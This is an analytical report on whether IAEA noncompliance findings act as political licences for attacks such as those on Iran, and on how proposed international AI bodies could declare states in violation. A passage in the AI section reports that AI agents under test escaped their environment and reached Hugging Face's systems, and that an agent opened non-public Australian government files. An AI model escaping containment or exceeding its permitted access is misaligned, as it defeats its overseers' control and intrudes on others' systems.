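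Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the sponsors of attacking safeguarded sites, disrupting inspections and then using the disruption "as a pretext" for a resolution. The Board referred Iran on the basis of two earlier resolutions, as The Express Tribune explains. Gharibabadi was half right, because the June 2026 resolution concerned the missing access, and inspectors had been visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow until Israel attacked. But the June 2025 finding, about the uranium traces, came before any bombing.

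When the Board sent its report, two states had already fought one war against Iran and started another, so the referral cannot have licensed either attack. In earlier cases the findings came first. The Board referred Iran in 2006 and UN sanctions followed, and Iraq was under findings for more than a decade before the invasion. The new referral could still help to excuse later strikes, but its sponsors probably had a more immediate purpose. Russia and China maintain that Iran's nuclear programme left the Security Council's agenda in October 2025, and the report gave Western governments a new reason to put it back.

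On 27 October 2026, the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on Iran, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Russia and China voted against but could not block it, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. Báo Mới's *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân*, which relays the UN's account, reports that Russia denied there was any basis for the discussion and Iran declared the matter closed. China again blamed the United States for the deadlock.

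The American delegate announced that Washington would work with other Council members on an independent multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, similar to the one that eleven governments run for North Korea. Britain uses the inspectors' work to defend these sanctions. At another Council meeting in 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, the British delegate cited more than 60 IAEA reports over six years as evidence of Iran's nuclear escalation.

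The Board met again in November. Iran had told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Russia and China backed that condition in a joint statement with Iran, which Al-Manar's *Joint statement at IAEA Board of Governors sets firm precondition* summarises. The three governments wanted an end to the attacks, the withdrawal of all threats, and "credible assurances" that neither would recur. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the damaged sites and that Iran should let them in.

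On 17 November American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island. The next day Grossi suggested "gradual, technical steps" that might bring inspectors back and build confidence for a wider agreement.

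## Do findings make governments and publics readier to accept force?

Findings may make force somewhat easier to defend, but there is little evidence that they persuade anyone who would otherwise object. Governments have generally not reacted more mildly to attacks on states under a finding than to attacks on other states. Surveys of Americans show more support for wars that the Security Council has approved, but a noncompliance finding is not approval for war. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether an IAEA finding raises support for an attack.

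### Seven attacks compared

In each of these attacks, the attacker suspected the target of seeking or hiding nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

| Attack | Was there a finding? | What the attacker claimed | How other governments reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | No. The IAEA had no complaint about Iraq's safeguards | Self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb | The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel in resolution 487 |
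| Dair Alzour reactor, Syria, September 2007 | Not until June 2011 | Nothing in public. Israel admitted the attack only in 2018 | Hardly anyone protested except Syria and a few of its friends |
| Iraq, January 1993 | Yes. The Council's president had declared new breaches within the previous week | Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force | The UN Secretary-General supported the first raid, and France objected to a later one |
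| Iraq, December 1998 | Yes, but it was six weeks old and concerned a decision that Iraq had since reversed | The revival argument | Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London, and China condemned the bombing |
| Iraq, March 2003 | Yes. The Council had declared a material breach four months earlier | The revival argument | France, Germany, Russia and China opposed the invasion, while Spain, Italy and others supported it |
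| Iran, June 2025 | Yes. The Board had voted the day before Israel attacked | Self-defence. Israel cited the finding once, and the United States did not cite it | Many Council members condemned Israel's attack, while the G7 leaders affirmed its right to defend itself |
| Iran, February 2026 | Yes, but it was more than eight months old and the Board had not referred it | An armed conflict with Iran was already under way | Russia, China and Pakistan objected, while several others mainly criticised Iran's counter-attacks |

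Israel drew more criticism for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because Iraq was in good standing with the inspectors. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and it was under IAEA safeguards. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that many policymakers and analysts condemned the raid for this reason and saw it as an indictment of the whole nonproliferation system.

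The Council adopted resolution 487 twelve days after the attack. It condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to IAEA safeguards. In the preamble, it recalled that Iraq was a party to the NPT and that, according to the IAEA, safeguards there had worked satisfactorily. It also called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution, which imposed no sanctions.

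Syria had hidden its reactor from the inspectors, so it could not appeal to a record of compliance. But other governments were not relying on a finding when they kept quiet about Israel's raid. Seventeen months after the raid, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009) wrote that the IAEA had strong evidence of a reactor but no proof yet. According to Fuhrmann, some observers concluded that other countries secretly welcomed its destruction. Both parties also made it easy to stay silent, because Israel offered no justification for others to accept or reject, and Syria could hardly object to the destruction of a reactor while denying that the building had been one.

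The two raids suggest that a state's record with inspectors can affect the reaction to an attack even if the Board has not voted, and that a good record may increase opposition more than a bad one reduces it. An earlier raid on Osirak complicates this. Iranian jets bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and did minor damage. Iraq's safeguards record was as clean then as it was the following June, but the Council never condemned Iran. Governments apparently saw the raid as part of a war that Iraq had started.

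Among the Iraqi cases, the reception got worse as the link between the finding and the attack grew weaker, which is what the licensing view predicts. But the attacks also grew, from short raids to four days of bombing to an invasion that overthrew the government, and other countries would have objected more to the larger attacks anyway. The targets also did not always match the accusation. By Fuhrmann's account, the 1998 bombing seems to have hit only one site relevant to the nuclear programme, a plant with machine tools that Iraq could have used for centrifuges.

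Seven attacks are too few to settle the question. Israel or the United States took part in all of them, and there were only three target countries. Of the two attacks without a finding, one drew the only unanimous condemnation in the table and the other drew the mildest reaction. The table also leaves out states that nobody attacked despite a finding, such as North Korea and Romania. A fair test would include them, as well as cases in which a government considered an attack and decided against it.

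### A common cause of findings and attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state bombed, or seriously considered bombing, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a government as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official had authorised one that did not take place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

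The version Fuhrmann and Kreps published in 2010 gives a coefficient of 2.845 for previous violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. A later team reran their data and code and got the same result. If the model is logistic, as is usual for rare yes-or-no events, a history of violence multiplied the odds of an attack by about 17. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to more than 120, because states have seldom attacked nuclear sites. The data could not have shown much about IAEA findings, since the Board had made only three by 2000, against Iraq, Romania and North Korea.

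Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that neither the risk of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deters attackers. If they are right about condemnation, a political licence that reduces it matters little. But some leaders have given fear of condemnation as a reason for holding back. In the 1980s India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Fuhrmann quotes the fear in New Delhi that "the international community would condemn us". In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the raid would have been easy militarily, but that bombing a country with no warning or "announced justification" would cause severe blowback.

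The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. India in the 1980s and the United States in 2007 both considered a strike and then rejected it. A study that treats considering an attack as a sign of willingness will not easily detect what stopped a government at the last moment. It could also miss the effect of feared retaliation, which seems to have restrained the United States over North Korea in 1994. Memoirs have their own weakness, since a leader may prefer to say that he feared condemnation than that he feared losing. Bush wanted a justification he could announce, but nothing in his account shows that a Board vote would have been enough.

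The statistical work did lead to a prediction about Iran. An article on the political science site Good Authority, written before Israel and Iran had fought openly, argued that the lack of past wars between them made an Israeli attack substantially less likely. The two countries struck each other's territory in April and October 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The theory did not include the IAEA, but it identified a condition for war that changed months before the Board voted.

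Even a much larger set of cases would not separate the effect of findings from the effect of the danger that leads to them. Suppose a country enriches uranium close to weapons grade and shuts out inspectors. The Board becomes more likely to find it in noncompliance, and its enemies become more likely to bomb it, even if the finding does not influence them. Findings and attacks would then tend to occur together although neither caused the other, a problem statisticians call confounding.

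A summary of cross-national research published by the Rising Powers Initiative reports that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, especially if it has territorial disputes. Once it has them, the risk drops sharply, though not below the risk for states that never sought them.

Kaplow (2015) examines why states enforce security treaties selectively. He argues that a country's pattern of membership across the many nonproliferation institutions reveals more about its attitude toward nonproliferation than NPT membership alone. If governments judge violators by such signs, their existing distrust of a country can make both a finding and a harsh punishment more likely.

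One way around the problem is to look for cases where the finding changed but the nuclear programme did not. Iran is a rough example. The Board chose not to make a finding in November 2003, then made one in September 2005 over largely the same breaches. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran fifteen months later, and nobody attacked the country. This suggests that a finding can help bring about sanctions, although Iran had also resumed uranium conversion in the meantime.

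The invasion of Iraq came after the country's nuclear programme had ended, while the findings against it remained in force. An advancing programme therefore cannot explain both the findings and the war. A mistaken belief that Iraq had such a programme still could, because governments act on the danger they perceive.

### What Security Council approval does to public opinion

Most of the research on public opinion concerns Security Council approval rather than noncompliance findings. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, studied changes in the American president's popularity during militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force. Presidents often gain popularity temporarily during such disputes, which political scientists call a rally. Using data from 1945 to 2001 and controlling for many other influences,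 they found that the rally was up to 9 percentage points larger when the Council supported the proposed use of force.

Nine points is a lot for a president who needs votes in Congress. But the Council has seldom supported an American war, so a few crises, such as Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, may account for much of the effect. The Council also tends to approve force against clear aggressors, whom Americans would be more willing to fight anyway.

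Survey experiments avoid the second problem because researchers randomly choose which people are told that the Council has approved. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi, Jason Reifler and Peter Feaver argued in 2011 that voters treat an international endorsement as a second opinion on the president's judgment. An endorsement should therefore matter most to people who distrust the president but value international institutions. In 2012, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz also found that American support for force was higher when the Council endorsed it.

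In 2006 the American political scientist Alexander Thompson explained why a powerful state might want Security Council approval for a war it could fight alone. Foreign leaders, he argued, worry about how far such a state means to go. Bringing a plan to the Council takes time and limits the state's freedom of action, so a government with unlimited aims would be reluctant to do it. A government that does so gives others some reason to believe that its aims are limited. Binder and Heupel group Thompson with scholars who think states use the Council to convey information about their intentions and the likely results of their policy.

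Foreign publics usually know few details. If a Council whose members have conflicting interests approves a war, people abroad can infer that the war serves more than the attacker's purposes and will probably have tolerable results. Their leaders can then support it with less political risk. Like Voeten, Thompson explains the value of approval without assuming that people regard the Council as a moral authority.

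A noncompliance finding provides much less of this information, because the attacker does not submit its plans to the Board or accept limits on them. Thompson's account therefore suggests that a finding is a weaker licence than Council approval, even for someone who completely trusts the inspectors.

Support for force should also depend on which countries vote for the finding. Governments that want Council approval often seek all fifteen votes, although they need only nine, and make substantial concessions to get them. One explanation is that the public judges from the vote whether foreign leaders agree. By this logic, the Board's decision to report Iran in 2006, with Russia and China among 27 supporters, should have reassured more people than the 2025 finding, which both countries opposed.

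The American public can support a war that the UN has not authorised. Smith and Lindsay (2003), in *Rally ‘Round the Flag*, describe Americans as divided before the Iraq war over whether to invade or rely on more UN inspections. Most of the doubts disappeared once the bombing began. Gershkoff and Kushner (2012) found high support among both Republicans and Democrats despite the lack of UN authorisation. Support was also high whether or not weapons of mass destruction turned up, which suggests that for many Americans it did not depend on whether the accusation was accurate.

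Opinion abroad was much more hostile, as Thompson's theory predicts. In Spain about nine in ten people opposed the war, but Prime Minister José María Aznar supported it anyway. After his party lost the 2004 election, the new government withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq.

### What an expert body's finding does

In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) come closest to testing the effect of an inspectorate's finding. In September 2024 they gave about 2,800 American adults two invented news stories set five years in the future. One was about a country whose troops might have invaded a neighbour, and the other was about a government that was imprisoning its opponents. In some versions the accused government declined to comment. In others it denied the facts, attacked the law as obsolete or unsuitable, or pleaded special circumstances, such as a need to defend itself against countries that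 harbour terrorists. Some participants who read one of these replies also read a rebuttal from a UN expert body.

The researchers then asked how strongly people supported four punishments (public condemnation, economic sanctions, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, and material help for the victims) and combined the answers into a single score. A denial lowered the score by 0.16, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a plea of special circumstances lowered it by 0.28. Attacking the law had no clear effect.

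The UN experts cancelled the effect of the accused's denial by saying that the evidence confirmed the violation. When the accused pleaded special circumstances, the experts' rebuttal recovered only about 0.1, so the excuse still helped. Reminding people that critics had called the UN biased made no clear difference.

Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials from nine countries, recruited through LinkedIn, and found a broadly similar pattern. Officials from richer countries such as Britain and Canada seemed to respond to special circumstances, while those from countries such as India and Nigeria seemed to respond to denials, but these differences could be due to chance. Only 2 per cent of those invited took part, and more than half of the final group were American.

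Iran has used all three kinds of reply. It denies having a weapons programme, accuses the IAEA of political bias, and says that war has made inspections impossible. If the American results apply to safeguards, inspectors can answer the denial most effectively, because they can report what they have measured. They would find it harder to overcome the claim that circumstances excuse the breach, particularly since other states did bomb the sites.

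The invasion story is also relevant to attackers because the accused government had itself used force. Respondents were less willing to punish it when it claimed self-defence, even when UN experts called its action a flagrant violation. They might be even less willing to punish a government that could add a noncompliance finding to its claim, and the finding would then be a political licence. But Morse and Pratt did not test this combination or ask whether respondents would support military force. The UN experts also spoke only in reply to a government's defence, so the experiment cannot show what effect their finding would have had by itself.

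A better experiment would be fairly easy to design. All respondents would read that a country could build a bomb within months. Half would also read that the IAEA Board had found it in noncompliance, and the other half that the Board had made no finding. Respondents would then say whether they supported sanctions, air strikes and lending bases to an attacker. Because both groups would read about the same capability, the design would remove the confounding that makes the historical cases hard to interpret. Tomz and Jessica Weeks used a similar method in a 2013 study, in which British and American respondents were less willing to attack a country's nuclear sites if it was a democracy.

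The University of Maryland's *Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less* reports that on the eve of Israel's attack in June 2025, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats opposed American military action against Iran's nuclear programme. Days after the American bombing, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll found that 27 per cent favoured using the bombs dropped on the nuclear sites, 35 per cent opposed it and 37 per cent said they did not know enough to answer. Too much happened in those two weeks for these polls to isolate the effect of the Board's vote.

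Party loyalty seems to have had a large effect. The American Conservative compares two polls from around the time of the June strikes. When CNN asked about "President Trump's decision" to attack, 78 per cent of Republicans approved. When the Economist and YouGov asked about bombing the same facilities but did not name him, 57 per cent of Republicans were in support. The questions differed in other ways, so the president's name may not explain the whole 21-point gap.

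Americans also look for domestic approval. After the second campaign began, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran* reported that half of Americans supported strikes against the nuclear programme, but most wanted Congress to approve them.

A June 2026 survey by IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University, found that 57 per cent of Americans considered a nuclear-armed Iran a very or extremely serious long-term threat. Only 18 per cent thought that diplomacy or sanctions could definitely or probably stop Iran from getting the bomb. A noncompliance finding might contribute to that pessimism by putting a country's failure to cooperate on record, but so might a year of war or hearing a president say that talks have failed.

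### How to tell a licence from a pretext

If a finding is a licence and not just a pretext for the attacker to cite, it should change what somebody does. The best evidence would therefore come from governments and legislators who were undecided before the finding.

The timing of an attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can time an attack to follow a vote it does not need. The Washington Examiner's *IAEA report showing Iranian noncompliance preempted Israeli attack* reported that the finding came shortly before the bombing, which invites readers to connect the two. Records of a government postponing an attack because the Board had not yet voted would be more convincing.

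The timing of events in 2003 suggests that the inspectors had little influence on the American decision to go to war. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Inspectors' Risk in Iran* (2012) says the American ambassador to the IAEA telephoned ElBaradei at one in the morning on 17 March and advised him to remove his staff from Baghdad immediately. Ten days earlier, ElBaradei had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States wanted the inspectors out before it started the war, which it would do regardless of what they found next.

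The behaviour of reluctant allies is more informative. France joined the raid on Iraq on 13 January 1993 but objected that the American missile strike on the Zaafaraniyah uranium enrichment plant four days later went beyond the Council's resolutions. Concern for what the Council had said apparently helped France to join the first attack and led it to oppose the second. This is probably the best evidence for the licensing view, though it rests on declarations by the Council, not by the IAEA.

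Parliamentary votes, especially close ones, offer another test. In January 1991 the US Senate authorised war against Iraq by 52 votes to 47, six weeks after the Council had approved force. UN approval might have decided the result by swaying only a few senators. A historian would look for senators who had opposed the war before the Council voted and cited its decision when they changed sides. Speeches by senators who had always favoured war would not help, because supporters cite any argument that helps their case.

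Requests for bases and airspace are an even harder test, because a government that grants them accepts some of the risk of retaliation. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted 264 to 250 to let American troops use its territory, but 19 abstentions left the motion three votes short of the majority it needed. Members knew that the Council had declared Iraq in material breach, but this did not persuade enough of them. A resolution authorising force might have, though with such a small margin almost any change could have altered the outcome.

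Comparable evidence on Iran would come from how other governments answered Israeli and American requests for help before and after the Board's vote on 12 June 2025. If a government refused in May, agreed later in June, and recorded the vote as its reason in internal papers, that would clearly support the licensing view. If governments' answers stayed the same, the finding probably did no more than help them explain decisions they had already made.

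## Which proposed AI bodies could declare a state in violation?

No international AI body could issue a binding finding against a state in late 2026, and no global treaty limited how powerful a state's AI systems could be. Researchers have proposed bodies that could make such findings. In the most detailed proposal, the United States and China would decide together whether a member had broken the rules, but any member could attack a suspected AI project without waiting for that decision. The milder proposals would punish a state by withholding computer chips or trade.

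### What existed in late 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, studies AI systems and their effects, and does not judge whether governments have kept their promises. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full assessment for 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the report as a shared evidence base for UN members. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, quotes the panel's "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" and objects that nobody can decide what counts as a risk without political assumptions. He has a point, but an assessment of AI risks that rests on political assumptions still does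 not find a state in violation.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* quotes the panel as calling this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI. The panel did not accuse any state, and the United States did not belong to any AI treaty that it could have broken. A government could still quote the warning in a speech, much as governments quote IAEA reports.

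Australia had a more direct grievance. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site, though a review found it had not reached sensitive personal data. Australia could complain to the company or to Washington, but there was no inspectorate it could ask for a finding of noncompliance.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion among governments and cannot bind anyone. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027. The UN General Assembly also scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. Biometric Update lists the power to enforce AI rules among the issues governments have not settled.

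*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists a network of national AI institutes in ten countries, together with the European Union's AI Office. The institutes test companies' models for dangerous abilities but have no authority over foreign governments. The EU comes closest to an exception, because its Court of Justice can rule that a member state has failed to apply EU law, including the AI Act, and can fine it. But the Act does not cover military systems, so the court could not use it against a government that built a dangerous AI for its army.

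The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), which reports the speech, mentions no power to judge either side's conduct.

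The newest proposals are vague about whether an AI body could declare a state in violation. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him as wanting it "backed by independent and credible oversight". Such an overseer could probably criticise a government by name, but Guterres did not say so, and he leaves office at the end of December. One candidate to succeed him wants AI regulated like nuclear weapons, according to the headline of AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

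### What would break the fullest draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit which warns that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction, has published the most complete text of an AI treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone such AI, possibly for decades. They define artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that many of its numbers are guesses.

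Nobody can reliably tell what an AI will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computing used for training, which is usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer could use up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to report the job beforehand, open its code and data to inspectors, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft forbids training unless the coalition grants an exception for something like medical technology. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

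These limits are low. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and that between 50 and 100 existing models were over the strict limit by the middle of 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only above 10²⁵, and Belfield describes 10²⁶ as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024. A job of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be a grave violation under one set of rules and fall below the notification threshold under another. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year.

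A numerical limit gives a government less room to argue about what the rule means. Scher and colleagues compare it with a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Evidence of a violation could still be hard to get. The draft would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the strict limit of 10²⁴. But a hidden cluster of 1,000, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would pass that limit in about a month. Satellites can spot buildings with 10,000 or more of these chips, but smaller ones would be easier to hide. Inspectors would also depend on sales records, electricity use, informants and spies.

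Some violations would not involve a large computer. The draft restricts research that would make powerful AI much cheaper to train, and members could not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they worked. A finding might then depend on whether an unpublished idea counted as a general advance or as a permitted improvement to something like medical software.

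The head of the coalition's technical staff could also lower the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if delay would be a security risk. Large training jobs often last for months, so one that was legal when it began could become a violation before it ended.

The draft's most consequential sentence is in its definitions, where Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission aims to create superintelligence. A nuclear noncompliance finding involves no such presumption. Under the draft, a company that used twice the permitted computing to build a better translation program would count as trying to build something that could kill everyone, and so would the government that let it. The presumption spares inspectors the nearly impossible task of proving intent, but it would also lead to many false accusations, and the draft gives the accused no way to rebut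 the presumption.

### Who would decide that a member had broken the rules

A Coalition Technical Body would keep the accounts, set the technical rules and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council would have political control. The United States and China would be its first members and could admit others. The Council would appoint the technical body's head, and each member could veto the body's decisions. The Council could act only by consensus.

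Scher and colleagues say they modelled their proposed Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board can make a finding by majority vote, whereas the Council could not find the United States or China in violation unless that country's own government agreed. This arrangement fits what Simpson calls legalised hegemony, although the draft holds the two powers to the same training limits as everyone else, which the NPT does not do for nuclear weapons.

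Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The Council would have to approve the request by consensus, and the host would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused state and the requesting state would have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to receive more than 20 such visits a year unless the Council changed the limit.

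The model for this procedure is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues would instead let a single Council member stop one, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese laboratory and the United States could block one of an American laboratory. The procedure would therefore be weakest where inspections matter most, in the two countries that do most of the world's advanced AI work.

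To compensate, the draft lets both powers run their own intelligence operations and requires the technical body to pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. That may be the only arrangement either would accept, but it abandons Blix's rule that inspectors give governments no intelligence. Air forces could also use the lists of chip sites to pick targets. Scher and colleagues say one reason to gather chips in a few places is to make them easier for others to disable.

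Article XI sets out what happens when one member suspects another:

1. The complaining state notifies the other and informs the Council.
2. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, it may ask the Council to judge the matter or to order a challenge inspection.
4. The Council may have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical meetings and recommend a solution.
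5. If the Council decides that the accused broke the agreement, it may impose more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "Protective Actions".

The fifth step is the draft's equivalent of a noncompliance finding. The draft does not specify how strong the evidence must be and provides no appeal. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN Security Council, as the chemical weapons body can. The process is much faster than that of the IAEA, which first reported Iran to the Security Council about three years after inspectors visited Natanz. But it could still be slow, because the Council decides by consensus and the draft sets no deadline for its decision.

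### Article XII and the right to act first

In the draft, "Protective Actions" means sabotaging computers, seizing chips, or bombing AI hardware and the buildings that house it. The Council may recommend these actions, but a member does not need its recommendation. Article XII allows a member to act if it has "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder steps must come first, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The draft does not define an emergency or require a state to try every milder step.

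No prior finding is necessary, so the attacking state would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible. The presumption in Article II would make that easier, because a government with evidence of one unauthorised training job over the limit would not have to show what the job was for. Scher and colleagues hope that states would wait for a ruling because the deadlines are short, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Unlike most treaties, however, theirs would give the state permission in advance.

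The permission also covers attacks on states that never joined. Article XI deals with complaints against members, and a non-member cannot breach the agreement, but Article XII still applies to it. A state could not protect itself by making few promises, as it can in the nuclear system. If it refused to join, it would lose access to AI chips and remain a possible target. A member that left would have to give a year's notice, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters, and accept that others could still act against it.

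Article XII requires an attacker to try to spare civilians where practical, and forbids it from using the action as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. In return, other members promise not to retaliate or regard the attack as aggression. Members would in effect grant one another a political licence to attack before knowing who the target would be.

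The Council reviews the attack afterwards. If it decides the attack was unnecessary or excessive, it can penalise the attacker under Article XI. But it presumably needs consensus for this too, which would let the United States and China, the members best able to carry out such attacks, each block a judgment against itself.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without joining, as it does with the IAEA. China would then sit on the body that judged Taiwan. It could also claim to have credible evidence of a violation at a Taiwanese factory and act alone. The ban on seizing territory is meant for cases like this, but China could veto a finding that it had broken the ban.

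Article XII probably could not make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful. A treaty cannot remove the rights of states that did not sign it, and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Scher and colleagues therefore appeal to self-defence under Article 51, which they stretch to cover pre-emptive action. On a strict reading of Article 51, neither training an AI nor enriching uranium is an armed attack. Members might argue that they had consented in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such open-ended consent.

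Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the UN sanctions on Iran, the computer virus that damaged its centrifuges, the June 2025 bombing of Iran, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They warn that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it works. These precedents do not show that bombing is legal either, since the Security Council authorised neither the 1998 nor the 2025 strikes.

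Scher and colleagues have a reasonable argument for putting the threat of force in writing. Arms control treaties usually leave it unspoken, and a state that decides to attack invents its justification afterwards, as the United States and Britain did with vaguer texts on Iraq. With an explicit article, a violator knows what to expect and critics have a standard for judging an attack. But this works only if someone other than the attacker applies that standard. Requiring the technical body to confirm the evidence first, with a short deadline for emergencies, would keep most of the deterrent and remove much of the danger.

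### Designs that rely on chips, certificates and trade

Many people who want an "IAEA for AI" have in mind something milder than the IAEA. A close copy would leave serious penalties to the Security Council, where the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have a veto. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls for a body with a similar but not identical role to the IAEA's. Much of its evidence would come from chips, which could keep tamper-resistant records of how people use them. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that such an agency was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

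Belfield would start with national regulation, under which each government would make its companies report large training jobs, assess the risks and accept audits. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check that governments applied them. As a penalty, a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Belfield also imagines a joint AI project run by the United States and its allies, with access to the project's computing as a further reward for taking part.

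An inspectorate has to show that a state did something wrong, whereas a certifying body can withhold its certificate until the state shows that its regulation is good enough. This penalty requires neither a finding of violation nor a Security Council vote, so a state may suffer a serious loss without being accused of anything specific.

The idea is older than Belfield's paper. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or individual projects. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified ones, and could stop selling them AI hardware. One of their models was the Financial Action Task Force, which judges how well countries fight money laundering and publishes a list of the worst. Banks avoid the listed countries, which include Iran and North Korea, although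 the task force is not based on a treaty and cannot order anyone to.

French President Emmanuel Macron revived the trade approach at the Barbados summit, saying that companies and countries should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. As reported, the proposal does not name anyone to check whether signatories follow the principles.

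| Design | Who makes the finding | On what evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article XI | The Executive Council, by consensus | Declarations, inspections, informants and national intelligence | More monitoring, loss of hardware, calls for sanctions, or a recommendation of Protective Actions |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Nobody beforehand. The attacking state judges for itself | "Credible evidence", with a presumption about the purpose of unauthorised training | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes, which the Council reviews later |
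| A close copy of the IAEA | A board of governments, by majority | Inspectors' reports | A demand to put things right, then referral to the Security Council |
| Belfield | An International AI Agency, which grants or withholds a certificate | Whether national regulation meets common safeguards | A ban on importing advanced chips |
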